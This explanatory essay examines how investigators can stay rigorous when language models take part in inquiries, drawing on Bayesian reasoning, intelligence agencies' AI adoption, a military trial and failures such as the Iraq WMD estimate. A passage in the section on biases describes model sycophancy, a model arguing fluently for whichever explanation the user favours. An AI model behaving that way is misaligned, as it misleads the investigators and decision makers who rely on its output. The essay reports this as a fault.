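# How human investigators can stay rigorous when a language model leads the inquiry

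## The stages of an investigation and what a language model takes over

An investigation is an organised attempt to find out what happened, what is happening or what will happen. Intelligence analysts, detectives, accident inspectors and scientists all carry out investigations, and in each field one person, the investigator, answers for the result. Until recently, the investigator and human colleagues also did nearly all of the reasoning, but language models have begun to change that. A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests in ordinary language. It can suggest explanations for a puzzling event, pick out the relevant documents and draft the conclusion. An inquiry is model-led when a language model does any of these things and a person reviews the output.

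### From question to report

Most inquiries pass through the same stages. Someone frames a question, lists possible explanations (hypotheses), gathers evidence, weighs it, and then concludes and reports. Intelligence services call their version the intelligence cycle. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which a decision maker states what they need to know, and collection, processing, analysis and dissemination follow. This order is an ideal, and in practice the work loops back because a finished report often prompts the next question.

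Suppose a factory making industrial pumps has sent out no trucks for three weeks, and a firm that buys its pumps asks an analyst to find out why. The wording of the question affects what the analyst looks for from the start. An analyst who asks "Why has the factory stopped producing?" assumes that production has stopped, and is unlikely to look for finished pumps stacked in a warehouse. Asking "Why has nothing left the gate?" keeps that possibility open.

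The analyst then writes down possible explanations: the main press has broken, a supplier has failed to deliver bearings, the workers are on strike, the haulage company is waiting for its money, or a rival customer has bought the entire output and asked the factory to hold it. The explanations under consideration at a given moment make up the hypothesis set. The set can grow later, but nobody looks for evidence about an explanation that is missing from it. Next, the analyst gathers evidence from local news, satellite images of the yard, customs records and phone calls. The hypothesis set largely determines whom the analyst phones.

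### How evidence shifts the odds

The weighing stage uses simple mathematics, which can be shown with two of the hypotheses, a bearing shortage and a broken press. Old presses break fairly often, so before looking at any evidence the analyst considers a breakdown four times as probable as a shortage. The prior odds of a shortage versus a breakdown are therefore 1 to 4.

Now the analyst learns that the factory's purchasing manager has been ringing round other bearing makers. If bearings have run out, calls like these are quite probable, say 80 percent. If the press has broken and there are bearings in stock, they are much less so, say 20 percent. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, which here is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives the new odds:

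new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 4 = 1

The odds are now even. If these two explanations are the only ones possible, the phone calls have raised the probability of a shortage from 20 percent to 50 percent. They don't settle the matter, though it is easy to feel that they do.

Next, the company that made the press mentions that it has had no service call. That is 90 percent probable if bearings are the problem and perhaps 30 percent probable if the press is broken, since the factory might use its own mechanics. The ratio is 3, and the odds on a shortage become 3 to 1, or 75 percent. (Multiplying ratios like this assumes that the second item is not the first one over again in another form.)

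A satellite image of trucks standing idle in the yard doesn't help an investigator choose between a bearing shortage and a broken press, because either would idle the trucks. If the image is 95 percent probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Twenty more such images would not change them either. This is easy to forget in practice, because each image fits the shortage, and a thick file of fitting items looks like a strong case. Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1, meaning that it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, has a chapter on the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure that scores each explanation by the evidence inconsistent with it.

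The percentages in such a calculation are usually guesses. Their main use is to make the analyst ask how probable the evidence would be if the favoured explanation were false. The calculation also leaves out any explanation that nobody has listed. If a rival customer has in fact bought all the pumps, the calculation above would still divide all the probability between a shortage and a breakdown.

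The analyst then writes the report. Under NATO doctrine, which Nitzl and colleagues followed in their study, analysts give separate ratings for the probability of the event and their confidence in the quality of the information. They rate probability on a five-step scale, where 60 to 90 percent counts as "likely". In the factory report, the analyst might call a bearing shortage likely, with moderate confidence, and leave out the phone calls, the idle trucks and the strike they briefly considered.

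### Human biases and model faults

Confirmation bias means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. An analyst who believes the press is broken phones repair firms and doesn't think to phone bearing makers. Expertise seems to offer little protection. In the foreword to Heuer's book, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, wrote that analysts too often interpret new information through their existing picture of a situation instead of using it to re-examine their premises. He added that experts are as prone to these traps as anyone.

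Anchoring means adjusting too little from a starting value or first answer. If the analyst first hears an estimate that deliveries will resume in two weeks, later estimates tend to stay near two weeks, even after news that would justify two months. This can happen even if the analyst never believed the first figure.

Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output when checking it oneself would have shown it was wrong. For example, an analyst might date the last shipment to February because a model's summary gives that date, even though the customs records on the analyst's desk show March.

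Sycophancy is a fault of the model, which tends to agree with what the user says or seems to believe. If an analyst types "it was the press, wasn't it?", the model may argue fluently for the press, then argue just as fluently for bearings when a colleague suggests them. Such agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the model would have agreed whichever explanation was true.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a strike notice that gives a date and names a union but was never issued. Links to source texts make hallucinations easier to catch, but Nitzl and colleagues caution that hallucinations can make it hard to trust a model's answers fully even when it supplies complete references.

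Human and machine failings can make each other worse. A sycophantic reply gives the analyst more that seems to support a hypothesis they already hold, and a hallucination does most of its damage when someone accepts it without checking.

### How much of the inquiry the model leads

Investigations involved delegation before language models. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in which decision makers hand their senses and their "sense-making" to a service because they cannot sit in on another country's deliberations. An investigator who uses a language model in turn delegates work to a machine, and how much they hand over varies a good deal.

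In the most limited arrangement, the model answers questions. The analyst asks when the last truck left the factory and receives a date, ideally with a link to the customs record. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, has described one example, the CIA's OSIRIS platform, which summarises open-source material and offers analysts a chatbot. The analyst still chooses the questions, maintains the set of hypotheses and can open the source, but doesn't see the documents that the search passed over.

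A model can also propose the next step, such as checking whether the bearing supplier has filed for insolvency or adding a strike to the list of possible explanations. The analyst sees each suggestion and can refuse it, which is a real safeguard. But the analyst doesn't see the steps the model didn't suggest, and after a dozen reasonable proposals the direction of the inquiry may be mostly the model's, even though the analyst approved every step.

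An agent, a model that carries out a chain of actions by itself using search tools and databases, takes over more of the investigation. Given the question about the factory, it draws up the hypotheses, runs the searches, weighs what it finds and hands over a report when it has finished. The analyst sees only the question, the report and whatever record the agent kept of the steps in between.

That record could improve on current practice. A contributor to The Cipher Brief observes that analysts usually send out a document without the alternative hypotheses they considered or the source biases they weighed, and argues that AI tools could log each step in a form that others can search and audit. The argument is fair, but a log only helps if somebody reads it, and the log of an inquiry that took in several hundred documents is long. It also can't be expected to include explanations that the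 agent never considered.

### What intelligence services have adopted

Officials of American intelligence agencies have described tools at all of these levels, although much of what they said in 2026 concerned plans.

The CIA has been the most specific. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The coworkers would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against the agency's professional standards and flag trends for human analysts. Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, and he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also promised that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That promise looks hard to keep, because key judgments are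 the conclusions of an intelligence report, and a tool that helps draft them is already part of the concluding stage.

Ellis added that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report written with no human involvement. These claims differ because a person may choose the topic and sources of a machine-generated report, or review it before it goes out.

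Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that in June 2025 Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said the agency was already circulating products that no human hand had touched. Each carries a label with a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result. A commander can learn from the label which stages ran without a person, but nothing Whitworth described would show which other readings of the image were possible. Whitworth did want a human to double-check the model in matters such as targeting and warning. By May 2026 the new director, Michele Bredenkamp, was finishing a plan for NGA to become an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026).

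The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, emphasizes the volume of material that AI could process. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that David Imbordino, head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, spoke in September 2026 of "looking at" how AI could sort far more material than analysts can now. A month earlier, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to every model on the market and insisted that a human would always "double-, triple-check" their output, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba was referring to a check for compliance with surveillance law and the agency's own rules, so a report could pass it and still be factually wrong.

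Senior US officials are pressing for rapid adoption of AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He also gave officials 120 days to produce standard methods for testing AI systems and a training curriculum for their users. Later that month the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an industry audience that the agency had completed nearly 400 technology purchases in six months and would take "smart risks", correcting course as it went (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). Ratcliffe maintained that only people can decide which path to follow. Some analysts want deeper change. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*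 that without it the intelligence services could become obsolete before they notice.

### What a trial can measure: the case of deepCOM

Only trials can show whether such tools improve analysis; statements by officials cannot. Nitzl and colleagues ran a trial in Germany with a program called deepCOM. It answers questions from a collection of documents and cites its sources, which puts it at the question-answering level. It also summarises texts and marks the names of people, places and organisations.

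The participants were soldiers on a master's course in intelligence. Each had 50 news articles and 30 minutes to brief a commander on the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. All the articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest did not mention it. Fourteen soldiers had the AI functions, and fifteen used the same screen with an ordinary keyword search. The soldiers spent the first 25 minutes giving short answers to questions about the attack, citing a source each time, and the last five rating how probable a series of ready-made statements was. Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without the AI functions or a time limit, and their answers served as the standard.

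The soldiers with AI averaged 18.2 points on the questions, against 11.5 for those without it. The gain was clearest on questions that could be answered with a word or a number. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant difference on questions that called for a longer reply with more argument. The AI group's probability ratings were also somewhat closer to the experts' (an average deviation of 0.85 against 1.04), though this difference was barely statistically significant. The AI group was no more confident in its ratings than the other group.

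Two of the questions were traps. The first was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the right answer was none. The second was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and the expected answer was also none. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers copied these answers, which one would want to know to judge automation bias.

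The design leaves other gaps. The experimenters framed the questions and wrote the statements, so the soldiers never had to come up with a hypothesis. This matters in a case like Khan Shaykhun, where Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike with gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran claimed that conventional bombs had hit a rebel gas store. A score based on agreement with seven experts also cannot show when the experts are wrong, or when an assisted soldier does better than they did. Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge the latter point, along with their reliance on students and a single scenario. They take the gap between the soldiers' 30 minutes and the experts' average of 3 hours 49 minutes as a sign that AI saves time, but 30 minutes was a limit imposed only on the soldiers.

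The trial is decent evidence that a language model helps people under time pressure find facts in a pile of documents. Anyone who has to answer for a model-led inquiry also needs to know whether the model narrows the set of hypotheses, so that the analyst at the pump buyer's office never thinks of the rival customer, and whether its first answer anchors the analyst's judgement, so that the analyst still favours a broken press after the evidence has turned against it. They also need to know whether, when the model invents a strike notice, somebody catches it before it passes from the draft into the report, and from there into the next analyst's file as an established finding.

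## How intelligence services reached wrong conclusions without AI

Intelligence analysts settled on one explanation too early, and copied mistakes from file to file, long before they had language models. The best-documented example is from October 2002, when American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They made this judgement in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of written assessment. An American-led coalition invaded Iraq five months later. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no stockpiles and no revived programmes.

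Official inquiries in the United States and Britain examined how intelligence services had misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. Senate staff read the underlying intelligence and interviewed more than 200 people for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, reported in March 2005, and its *Case Study* on Iraq traces individual sources in detail. In Britain, Lord Butler chaired the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). Both American inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though several Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed. Butler found neither deliberate distortion nor culpable negligence, as RFE/RL reported. If the inquiries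 were right, the errors came mostly from ordinary habits of work.

### An assumption left over from 1991

American analysts first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990, they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that the programme was far broader and closer to success than they had thought. Iraq then spent years obstructing United Nations inspectors, and analysts understandably concluded that Saddam Hussein hid weapons and was good at it.

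The WMD Commission considered this a reasonable hypothesis, but it became a presumption, and analysts began to require proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme. They were unlikely to get it because, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the agencies had no human source of their own collecting on these weapons inside Iraq after the inspectors left in 1998. Collectors were told to find out where the weapons were, on the assumption that they existed. When an Iraqi source denied that they existed, officers tended to assume that he was lying or didn't know.

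The agencies left the true explanation out of the hypotheses they considered. Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in 1991 but still behaved as though it had something to hide, partly because Saddam feared looking weak to Iran. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper examining whether he might have got rid of the weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region told the WMD Commission that such an idea would have been very hard to publish even as a "red-team" exercise, in which a group deliberately argues against the accepted view.

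With that possibility gone, failed searches could look like confirmation. In one memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searching for mobile weapons plants "indicate they are well hidden". But an empty search has to count at least a little against the thing sought. Suppose hidden weapons would escape a given search 80 percent of the time. If there are no weapons, the search comes up empty every time. The likelihood ratio of an empty search, for weapons against no weapons, is then 0.8 ÷ 1 = 0.8. Ten such searches, each an independent attempt, would reduce odds of 9 to 1 in favour of weapons to about even:

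9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1

Real searches aren't independent, because one good hiding scheme can defeat all of them. The correct change was therefore a smaller reduction, but it could not have been an increase.

### Curveball

In November 1999 an Iraqi who called himself a chemical engineer asked for asylum in Germany. He told the German foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans passed their interviews to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 under the code name Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), following CBS News, gives his name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. In the interviews he spoke English and Arabic, interpreters translated his words into German, and American officers translated the German into English.

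Nobody on the American side took charge of finding out whether the source was honest. Pentagon intelligence officers told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging him was the analysts' job. The analysts checked what they could from their desks. His account was detailed, the machinery he described was technically feasible, and satellite images showed buildings where he said they were. All of this was quite probable if he was telling the truth, but also fairly probable if he had only worked at one of the sites and read some published literature, which is roughly what a sceptical CIA officer argued at a heated meeting in December 2002.

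Several checks gave reason to doubt Curveball. The only American intelligence official to meet him before the war reported that he seemed badly hung over and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his story. Satellite images showed a wall across the path supposedly used by the mobile plants he had described, but analysts dismissed it, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites.

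The agencies' wording about Iraq's biological weapons grew firmer over two years. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had a mobile production capability, and in the October estimate the agencies wrote that Baghdad "has" biological weapons. A CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that the sentence in the estimate should have begun with "we assess". The agencies raised their assessment mainly because of the reports of mobile plants, though other information contributed, such as building work at factories with possible military uses.

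Officers passed doubts up the ranks much less effectively. A CIA division chief recalled that in autumn 2002 a German official had privately warned him that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He later said that he had warned both Tenet and Tenet's deputy before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the story at the United Nations in February 2003. Prados recounts that both men denied it. The commission couldn't determine who was right, but it noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the ranks.

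The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, after obtaining travel records showing that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been at the scene of a fatal accident at a weapons plant. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Arms Control Association, 2004) reports that Butler's committee criticised British intelligence for its own "over-reliance" on questionable human sources. The Acronym Institute lists recent production of biological agents among the claims that the British had to withdraw after the war.

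### Counting one source many times

Circular reporting means counting several reports as independent when they come from one source. A hundred reports from Curveball all rested on one man's word. Once an analyst has counted a story, hearing it again from the same source doesn't make it more likely to be true, though it usually feels as if it does. The commission made the same complaint about the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence summary that the president receives each morning. A "daily drumbeat" of items on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when every item came from the same source.

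After the invasion, soldiers found two odd-looking trailers that the CIA presented as probable mobile weapons plants. Officers showed photographs of them to Curveball, who picked out components like those he had described. The trailers and his story then seemed to confirm each other. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen. Agreement between countries could mislead in the same way, because at least one foreign service that backed Curveball's account was also receiving his reports.

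In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claim about the mobile plants to multiple sources. Three other people had mentioned something similar, but in only one report each, which was very thin corroboration. One of them later took back his story. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Pentagon service issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it never recalled his original report or attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which report it concerned. By July his claim was back in finished intelligence, and from there it went into the estimate and Powell's speech.

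### Three judgements at 80 percent

Analysts can also become overconfident through layering, which means building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The judgement about Iraq's chemical weapons is an example. Satellite images showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots, and the Iraqi army had used such trucks in chemical weapons shipments in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were again moving chemical weapons. They then inferred from the number of shipments that the weapons were already in the army's supply system, and concluded from this that Iraq had restarted production within the past year.

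The analysts put no percentages on these steps, but suppose each was 80 percent likely, given that the one before it was true. The probability that all three hold is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

So the chain supports its conclusion at only about 51 percent, even though each link is likely. Iraq might have restarted production without the trucks, so the overall probability could be higher, but other evidence would have to justify the difference. The first link was also the weakest. The commission pointed out that such trucks might equally have been there to supply water or fight fires. If the first link is 50 percent likely and the others stay at 80 percent, the chain supports the conclusion at 32 percent.

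Even the rise in truck traffic was doubtful. The United States began photographing many more Iraqi sites in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice more shipments. Some depots had no earlier series of pictures to compare with, and many analysts didn't know the coverage had changed.

Analysts also based judgements about one subject on judgements about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports of biological weapons reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The estimate's findings on biological and chemical weapons therefore seemed separate, but both relied on the same fabricator.

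The agencies produced the estimate on Iraq's weapons in under three weeks, after senators asked for one ahead of a vote on war. Work began by 12 September, a draft was circulated on the 23rd, and the heads of the agencies approved the text on 1 October. Estimates typically take three to six months. To save time, the drafters took language from existing papers without re-examining the sources behind the old judgements. They also skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official told the Senate committee that such experts would have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held a different view. The agencies listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "high confidence". Where they admitted gaps in their knowledge, they sometimes suggested that the programmes were bigger than the ones they could see.

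### October 1973: good warnings and a fixed idea

The Iraq analysts had poor information and saw a threat that wasn't there. In 1973, Israeli intelligence missed a real threat despite having much better information. On 5 October, Israel's Military Intelligence still rated the probability of war as low. Egypt and Syria attacked the next day, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur.

Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence officers relied on what Israelis came to call "the concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. A highly placed Egyptian source had supplied material showing that Egypt's leaders did think this way. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his commanders that they would fight with the weapons they had, and the officers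 kept relying on the concept after Egypt's policy had changed.

Israeli Military Intelligence then discounted one warning after another. In late September, King Hussein of Jordan told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Military Intelligence attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of an Israeli strike and believed the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal was an exercise. In the first days of October, a junior officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass them on. When Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria, analysts were puzzled but kept to their assessment. Their position had been strengthened that spring, when Israel took costly precautions against an Egyptian attack that never came. The head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, had been the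 one calling that attack unlikely.

A commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, issued its first report in April 1974. It found that Military Intelligence had ample warning signs but misjudged them because its chiefs clung to the concept. It also faulted Zeira for assuring the army, without a sound basis, that it would get advance warning of war, and recommended his removal. The commission called for stronger research staffs in the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to end Military Intelligence's near-monopoly on national assessments.

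Military Intelligence also set up a small unit to act as devil's advocate. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, explained in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's officers write papers against the division's conclusions and send them directly to the director. The unit was still operating in October 2023, when Israel was surprised again, this time by Hamas. That is serious evidence against the unit's effectiveness, although outsiders cannot count the errors it may have prevented in the previous fifty years.

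American agencies had comparable procedures in 2002, and the Senate committee found no sign that anyone had used them to question whether Iraq had active programmes. The closest they came was a contractors' review of aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. The contractors finished in a day, saw only the CIA's material and didn't speak to the Department of Energy, whose experts disagreed with the CIA.

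### How much could better analysis have changed?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had also studied the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the inquiries expected too much of good method and tended to assume that a wrong answer must have come from bad reasoning. In Jervis's view, the analysts did reason badly in places, but they also chose the most plausible explanation of Saddam's behaviour. Careful work would have ruled out Curveball and the trucks as evidence and shown how little evidence remained. Analysts would still have thought that Iraq probably had weapons, but with much less confidence.

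A good deal of evidence supports Jervis's argument that better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but probably not changed their conclusions. Saddam's own generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the most sceptical agency on the nuclear question, raised no significant dissent on biological weapons. The WMD Commission conceded that more imaginative analysis would not necessarily, or even probably, have reached the right conclusion. Jervis's argument is weaker for the nuclear programme. The State Department's bureau found that case unconvincing, and the aluminium tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. A better reading of that evidence might well have changed the conclusion. Lower confidence would have been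 useful even if it hadn't, because a government deciding on war needs to know whether its analysts are nearly sure or just think something more likely than not.

Richard Betts had argued more broadly that reforms can't be relied on to prevent intelligence failures in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), an article written partly in response to the 1973 surprise. He argued that some failures are inevitable because evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and leaders and analysts can only interpret it through what they already believe. He also thought that each remedy creates new problems. If a service gives the alarm more readily, it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and people stop listening. Planning for the worst case is expensive and may provoke the enemy. Leaders who receive several competing analyses can pick the one they like. Colleagues learn to discount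 an official devil's advocate because the objections become routine, or, if they take every objection seriously, they become unable to act.

Reformers reply that much of what went wrong in 2002 did not involve this dilemma. The WMD Commission expected analysts only to have been "less wrong" about Iraq and more candid about what they didn't know. Attaching a fabrication notice to the report it concerns doesn't cause false alarms, and neither does telling readers that a judgement rests almost entirely on one man whom no American is allowed to question. The Army's rocket experts had not looked up the specifications of the Iraqi rocket in question when they advised that Iraq's tubes were too precisely made for rockets, though checking would have taken very little effort.

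The reformers have the stronger argument on this point. Betts's argument applies more strongly to their larger proposals, such as standing teams of contrarians. The commission wanted those teams to be "licensed to be troublesome", but it also called them an incomplete solution and urged analysts to test alternatives against each piece of evidence as it came in. Congress had already passed a law in December 2004 requiring the agencies to provide for alternative analysis, and structured analytic techniques spread through the agencies in the following years.

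### What failures can't teach

Everyone who investigates a failure already knows the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and judge how probable various outcomes had been. Those who had been told the outcome rated it as more probable, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The Senate committee's staff tried to guard against this by setting aside post-war discoveries until they had finished analysing the pre-war intelligence. This was sensible, but Fischhoff's results suggest that it can't have worked fully.

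Selection is a harder problem, because governments order inquiries into disasters. The WMD Commission's *Looking Back* notes that Iraq was one of three countries the president specified for study. Nobody appointed a commission to examine a year of routine estimates that turned out well. Inquiries can therefore show in detail how errors happen, but not how often. They also can't easily show which habits are dangerous. If analysts relied on inherited assumptions in nine out of ten failures and nine out of ten successes, the habit would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and wouldn't help predict the next failure. Explaining away a lack of evidence can also lead to a correct conclusion, as it would have in 1990 for an analyst who said that Iraq was hiding its nuclear work.

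Intelligence analysts' record looks better when their ordinary judgements are counted. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts were good at telling which events would occur, and they tended to be underconfident. But these forecasts concerned events that anyone could check afterwards. In Iraq, analysts had to judge what weapons a secretive government already had, and the answer became clear only after the invasion.

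## Whether model assistance narrows the hypotheses considered

Before the Iraq war, American intelligence agencies did not consider the true explanation for Iraq's behavior, and weighing the evidence more carefully could not have added it to their list. A language model might help by suggesting explanations that an investigator would miss, but it might also suggest the same few explanations to every investigator.

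### What an omitted hypothesis costs

Suppose the analyst studying the pump factory has three explanations left: a bearing shortage (40 percent probable), a broken press (30 percent), and a rival customer who has bought up the pumps (30 percent). The analyst then learns that the factory's electricity use hasn't fallen. This is 80 percent probable if the factory is working normally for the rival. It is 10 percent probable if bearings have run out, because the factory might go on making casings for a while, and 2 percent probable if the press, which uses the most power, is broken.

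With three explanations, Bayes' theorem is easier to apply to probabilities than to odds. The investigator multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all three.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Result with all three | Result without the rival customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
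| Bearing shortage | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 14% | 87% |
| Broken press | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 2% | 13% |
| Rival customer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 84% | not listed |

With all three hypotheses on the list, the rival customer ends with a probability of 0.24 ÷ 0.286, or 84 percent. If nobody has thought of the rival customer, the same evidence gives the bearing shortage 0.04 ÷ 0.046, or 87 percent, so the analyst is quite sure of the wrong explanation.

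Normal electricity use is improbable under both of the remaining explanations. This warning sign is easy to miss if an analyst looks only at the likelihood ratio, which favours bearings five to one. An analyst who also checks how probable the evidence is under the best explanation will get 10 percent, and might start looking for another explanation.

Adding a false explanation does much less damage. Suppose the analyst also lists a strike, gives it a 10 percent prior, scales the other priors down to make room, and judges normal electricity use 2 percent probable during a strike. The rival-customer explanation then ends at 83 percent instead of 84. The main drawback is the time spent checking on the strike, so a list that is somewhat too long is usually better than one that is too short.

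### One analyst's list and everyone's list

A model can give each investigator more explanations to consider while reducing the number of different explanations that investigators consider between them. Suppose ten analysts at ten firms are trying to explain what is happening at the same factory. Working alone, each thinks of four explanations, and because their backgrounds differ, the ten lists together contain fifteen. Using the same model, each analyst lists seven, but the lists are nearly identical and together contain only nine. The lost explanations may include one that only an analyst who used to be a haulage manager would have thought of.

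Several studies suggest that AI help can make people's ideas more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that it improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more similar to one another. In 2025 Lennart Meincke and two colleagues found a similar loss of variety when they reanalysed an experiment in which people used ChatGPT for everyday problems such as choosing a gift. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, also cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers that linked AI tools to higher individual productivity and a narrower range of topics across science. That analysis is weaker evidence that AI causes the narrowing, because scientists who adopt AI might have chosen different topics from other scientists anyway.

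### What the experiments on product ideas found

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The students wrote theirs in 2021, before chatbots were widely used, for a course that asked for products college students could buy for $50 or less. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same brief, and for half its ideas they added six successful examples from earlier courses. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

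The model did worse than the students on diversity. The researchers measured diversity with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. An adjustable book holder and a laptop riser have a high cosine, while a strap for water bottles has a low cosine with both. The average cosine between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4, or 0.43 when GPT-4's prompt included examples. When the researchers had a model rewrite all 400 ideas to even out the style, 80 to 90 percent of the gap remained.

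Terwiesch and colleagues then reanalysed data from three earlier studies alongside their own, for a total of five datasets. Ideas produced with AI were more alike in every comparison, but the gap varied widely. When the task was to find alternative uses for an object, ideas from the older GPT-3 had an average similarity of 0.19, against 0.17 for Dutch students. When it was to identify problems that a more sustainable economy could solve, the figures were 0.45 to 0.64 with GPT-4 and 0.25 for people. Most investigations are more like the second task, because nobody knows in advance how many possible answers there are.

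Deng and colleagues compared the variety of ideas from 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, asking each for ten fitness products, one at a time. They were wary of measuring variety with embeddings, because embedding similarity can reflect wording rather than meaning. Descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both mentioned sensors and an app, while two people's nearly identical suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37. The researchers therefore used a model to sort every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and type of product, which allows 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 of these and GPT-4o's covered 89.

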